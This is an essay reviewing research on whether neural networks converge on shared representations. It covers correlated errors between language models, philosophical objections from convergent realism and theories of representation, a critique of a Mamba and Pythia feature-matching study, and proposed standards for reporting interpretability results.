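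Large language models do share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend and suggests that a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to prevent it.

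This goes against the idea that strong models are alike and each weak model is weak in its own way, since we would then expect their mistakes to differ. But random choice is too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Some answer keys may also be wrong. If the key is wrong for 4% of questions, and a model that scores 92% gives the true answer to all of those, half of its recorded errors are correct answers. As models improve, such questions would make up a larger share of their errors, and the models would appear to share more mistakes.

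Wrong answer keys are a less plausible explanation for shared errors in forecasting, where later events settle the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, although it comes from earlier research. Voting among models may therefore add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

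### Convergent realism

Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories come closer to the truth as science develops. Its supporters argue that science could hardly be so successful if its theories weren't at least approximately true. In the same way, one might argue that networks couldn't perform so well, and so similarly, unless they had captured how the world is.

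The philosopher Larry Laudan rejected this argument as applied to science. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), he argued that neither approximate truth nor reference to real things explains success in the way realists need. Early theories of atoms referred to something real but had little success. Nineteenth-century theories of light were very successful even though they relied on an ether that doesn't exist, so physicists could agree about the ether and still be wrong.

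One reply, which Psillos makes in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, is that if we are more selective about which theories belong on Laudan's list of successful but false theories, the list no longer shows that success and truth are unconnected. Realists can also point out that later theories often keep the parts of earlier theories that were responsible for their success. The equivalent for networks would be to trust only the shared features that are responsible for good performance, which researchers would need interventions to identify.

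Even a convincing defence of scientific realism would need further argument to apply to language models. Scientists test theories against experiments, which a false theory can fail. Language models are initially trained to predict text. If every text misdated Agincourt, a network that gave the correct date would have a higher loss than one that repeated the mistake, so success at prediction is evidence of truth only where the text is accurate.

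Laudan complained, in a passage that *Testing for Convergent Realism* quotes, that realists had never subjected their view to carefully controlled tests. Neural networks make such tests possible, because researchers can invent a world, write accurate and inaccurate texts about it, and check whether the networks converge on the facts or on the texts. Krestnikov's experiments do this on a small scale.

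### What the shared structure represents

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise a more basic difficulty with using similarity scores as evidence that networks increasingly represent reality itself. Engineers call any internal encoding of an input a representation. Philosophers usually also require that a state representing a dog be about dogs and be capable of being wrong. Landau and Keren do accept the modest claim that networks may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data.

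Their main argument is Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and occasionally when they see a horse in poor light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse caused a mistake. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and there was no mistake. The correlation between a state and its causes doesn't determine which description is correct.

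Similarity measures have the same limitation, because they only compare how two networks arrange their inputs. The four seasons arranged in a circle have the same geometry as the four points of the compass, so the shape doesn't determine what it is about. Landau and Keren treat the finding that wider networks get higher similarity scores by chance as a practical case of this problem, but it seems to be a separate issue. Calibration can correct for chance similarity, but even a perfect calibrated score wouldn't determine what the two networks' states are about.

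Teleosemantic theories connect what a state represents to its function. In the classical form, that function comes from evolution, so language models would have no representations. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning from feedback can also establish a function. On this version, it matters how later parts of a network use a state. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a vector for "France" from one model led another to answer "Paris", which is evidence of such use.

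The misdated battle shows why function matters. When a network associates Agincourt with 1425, we could say that it misrepresents the battle or that it correctly represents the date in the texts. Its similarity to other networks is the same either way. On a theory like Shea's, the answer may depend on the network's training. If training rewarded only predicting text, the network has arguably made no mistake. If later training rewarded true answers to questions about history, 1425 is an error, even if every other network associates the battle with the same year.

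## How to report a convergence whose cause is unknown

Researchers can't tell from similarity scores what two networks represent, and often nobody knows what made the networks similar. Researchers can still publish what they found if they claim no more than they measured.

### Wording that adds a claim

A single word can turn a measurement into a much stronger claim:

| What researchers observed | How they might put it | What the wording adds |
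|---|---|---|
| A feature in one model is often active on the same words as a feature in another. | The models share a feature. | What holds for one feature also holds for the other. |
| Two models have a similarity score of 0.6. | The models converge. | Earlier or smaller versions were less similar. |
| Both models' number embeddings have a peak at period 10. | Both models discovered the decimal system. | Each model worked out something about numbers, instead of absorbing a pattern from its text. |
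| Both models have the peak, and both learned from web text. | Both models have the peak because they learned from web text. | With different text, the peak would change or disappear. |

The verb "converge" is easy to misuse because it suggests a trend, while the noun "convergence" usually means similarity at a single time. Showing a trend requires measurements at several model sizes or stages of training.

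Saying that networks converge "because" of something requires the most evidence, and Simon and colleagues adjust their wording to the evidence they have. For networks with random features, they call similar representations a consequence of the law of large numbers. For deep linear networks, they write that the similarity "can be proven" to arise from gradient descent. For more varied networks, they write only that recent evidence suggests the similarity originates in the structure of data.

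### What a reader needs to know

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The grade of sameness | Drawing a conclusion that needs a stricter match, such as moving a probe between models that agree only on nearest neighbours |
| The measure, with its scores for unrelated networks and for retrained copies of one network | Mistaking an ordinary score for a high one, or a limit of the method for a difference between networks |
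| Every model examined, including those without the feature | Taking a feature of selected models for a universal one |
| Overlap in training text, tokenizer and parent models | Counting one accident several times |
| Whether anyone tested what the feature does | Assuming that networks with similar activity compute in the same way |
| Whether the cause was tested, derived or conjectured | Treating a how-possibly explanation as an established one |
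| A result that would refute the claim | Keeping a claim that fits every possible result |

If researchers don't state the degree of similarity they found, compatible results can seem to contradict each other. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) makes this point about the evidence for and against universality, which comes from studies with very different scopes and standards of equivalence. Even a single set of autoencoders can support claims that seem opposed. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), many features don't recur individually when the random seed changes, but they lie in small subspaces that do recur.

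The choice of similarity measure also needs a reason. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) notes that the performance of these measures depends heavily on the task. It uses the ReSi benchmark, which contains networks of 14 architectures, trained from ten random seeds on seven datasets. One ReSi test checks whether pairs of networks with lower similarity scores also differ more in accuracy or output. If a researcher tries several measures and reports the most favourable one, a baseline for that measure alone cannot correct for the selection.

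Reporting failures to find a feature takes little space, and a few networks without it can greatly weaken the evidence for a shared constraint. "We found the circuit in six of the nine models we searched" is only slightly longer than "we found the circuit in six models", but it also discloses the three models where the search failed.

Mahner and colleagues give much of this information in their study of 162 vision models. They define universality relative to those models and test how much the choice of models and pictures matters. When they recalculated the scores with random samples of 32 models, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.97). It changed more when they left out whole model families (0.83) or used photographs of cluttered scenes (0.81).

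### Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m

The September 2026 comparison of Mamba and Pythia by Nagaraj and colleagues shows that a paper with many caveats can still draw a conclusion that goes far beyond its measurements. They ran 10 million tokens of Wikipedia through both models and recorded the activity in one middle layer of each. They then used autoencoders to convert this activity into 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. They matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature whose active tokens overlapped most with its own, and called the pair aligned if the overlap exceeded 0.35.

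| What they measured | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| Best overlaps from 0.234 to 0.412, all but three of them above 0.35 | 99.98% of Mamba's features lie near the upper end of the range, which is preliminary support for universality (abstract) |
| Which tokens activate the features of one layer in each model | The architecture may have negligible impact on "core semantic understanding" (abstract) |
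| The strongest activations of one closely examined pair of features | Mamba "is forced to" combine unrelated formatting in one feature to save room in its state (abstract) |
| Two finished models, with no change to the text they learned from | Their representations are "universally constrained by the statistical structure of the training data" (conclusion) |

The figure of 99.98% depends entirely on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.42, it would have been zero.

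The narrow range of the scores is odd, because if both dictionaries contained a feature for commas, those two features should overlap almost completely. Wang and colleagues, who searched all layers and used correlation, found that more than 30% of the features in a larger Pythia model had a Mamba match above 0.95. The range may be narrow because many of the features are active on a large share of all tokens. A Pythia feature that is active on every token has an overlap of 0.4 with any Mamba feature that is active on 40% of tokens, whatever the two respond to. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often their features are active, so readers can't check this.

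They acknowledge that they lack a baseline, and suggest getting one from random pairs of features. That baseline would be too low, because each reported score is the best of 32,768. It would be better to shuffle one model's record of activity across tokens and then repeat the whole search. Shuffling preserves how often each feature is active, so a Pythia feature that is always active would still score 0.4, showing that this score can arise by chance.

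The 99.98% match that Nagaraj and colleagues found between different architectures also lacks an upper reference point, such as the match between two autoencoders trained on the same layer of one model from different seeds. When Paulo and Belrose made that comparison on Pythia-160M, only 42% of the features matched. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter criterion, based on the autoencoders' weights, and a type of autoencoder that is less stable than the one Nagaraj and colleagues trained on Mamba. Still, a match of 99.98% between different architectures suggests that the criterion was lenient.

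Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. They describe their categories as partitions of the observed data, not absolute standards. They note that Pythia's larger dictionary may have inflated the number of matches, and that Mamba's smaller one may have caused unrelated things to share a feature. They present their account of such mixed features as a hypothesis. But they write in their conclusion that the findings "establish" a constraint from the training data, and that the two models have "virtually identical latent geometries". Overlap in active tokens can't support the second claim, because it doesn't measure the directions of the features.

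An abstract that claimed only what the data allow might read:

> We compared one middle layer of Mamba-130m with one of Pythia-70m, using one sparse autoencoder for each model and 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, we found the Pythia feature whose active tokens overlapped most with its own. These overlaps ranged from 0.23 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. We have not measured the overlap between unrelated features or between two autoencoders for the same model, so we cannot yet say whether the matches are close. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on versions of the same text collection. We did not test what causes the overlap or whether matched features affect the models' outputs in the same way. In one poorly matched pair, the Mamba feature responded to several unrelated kinds of formatting and the Pythia feature to only one. Mamba's fixed-size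 state or its autoencoder's smaller dictionary might explain this difference.

### Proposed standards

Several groups have proposed standards for research on how networks work internally, and most of these standards apply to claims of convergence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper asks researchers to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, which assumptions it needs, how uncertain it is and which rival explanations remain. They should also apply their method to systems that lack the supposed mechanism, such as the same network with random weights.

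If B random networks are tested and b of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 1/21, or about 0.048. One of the paper's experiments compared the trained language model BERT with 100 random versions of it. Linear probes on every layer of the trained BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews far better than chance, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random versions. Two trained models could therefore both pass this probe without having learned anything in common.

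*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting all explanations that fit equally well. In its simplest example, a network keeps two copies of its input and gives the right answer if either copy works. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return the first copy in one network and the second in an identical network, and researchers might then report a difference that doesn't exist. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on a single unstable estimate can create unjustified confidence.

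Comparing candidates with empty cases isn't always enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) proposes reporting how often a test accepts candidates known to be empty, how often it accepts genuine ones, and how often an independent test supports the candidates it accepts. One experiment fitted linear maps between the representations of Pythia models. The first test accepted a map if the map predicted new vectors well or if centered kernel alignment (CKA) exceeded 0.5. It accepted 12 of 20 deliberately broken maps. This is partly a fault of the rule, since CKA compares the two representations without using the map. A second test changed one model's activity, carried the change through the map and compared the effects on both models' outputs. It rejected all the broken maps and accepted the genuine one in all four settings.

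The other experiment selected autoencoder features that are unusually active before a particular token. This criterion correctly rejected all 16 empty features. But when the researchers removed the features it accepted, only 45% of those they could evaluate specifically affected the prediction of that token, compared with 0.5% of control features.

For causal claims, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose five requirements:

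1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test each core assumption, or say what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions. That is weak evidence, because the assessors read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, where no such section could appear. Lin and Liu also found none in a separate sample of ten papers, where the main text was searched, but one person assessed the papers and the sample wasn't random. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Under its first requirement, Nagaraj and colleagues would have had to decide whether "forced to" was a causal claim.

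*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers. This would especially help with claims of universality, since someone who fails to find a known feature in one new model may have too little for a paper.

### Room for conjecture

Requirements like these could discourage researchers from publishing ideas that are useful but hard to test. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for universality in 2020, and their proposal led to much of the later research. But they called their claims speculative, so a rule requiring accurate labels wouldn't have kept them from publishing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work that generates hypotheses, and Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that leave researchers free to explore.

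Some controls, such as shuffling labels or rotating activity at random, take little computation. Testing the effect of training text usually means training new models, which many researchers can't afford, but they can still say that nobody has tested the cause. Lin and Liu accept that a required section could fill up with stock phrases. It is harder to be vague about what result would refute a claim, because the researcher has to name an outcome that could occur.

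Nagaraj and colleagues' broadest conclusion, that training text influences a language model's features more than architecture does, would make a good conjecture. To test it, researchers could train small Transformers and Mamba models on two very different collections, such as encyclopedia articles and film dialogue, with the same tokenizer and several random seeds. They could then run the same new texts through all the models and compare them using autoencoders of equal size. If the conjecture is right, a Transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same collection should match better than two Transformers trained on different collections. If the two Transformers match better, the conjecture is wrong for these models. Researchers could also test whether Mamba combines unrelated formatting in the same feature because its state is too small. If so, otherwise identical Mamba models with larger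 states should have fewer mixed features.
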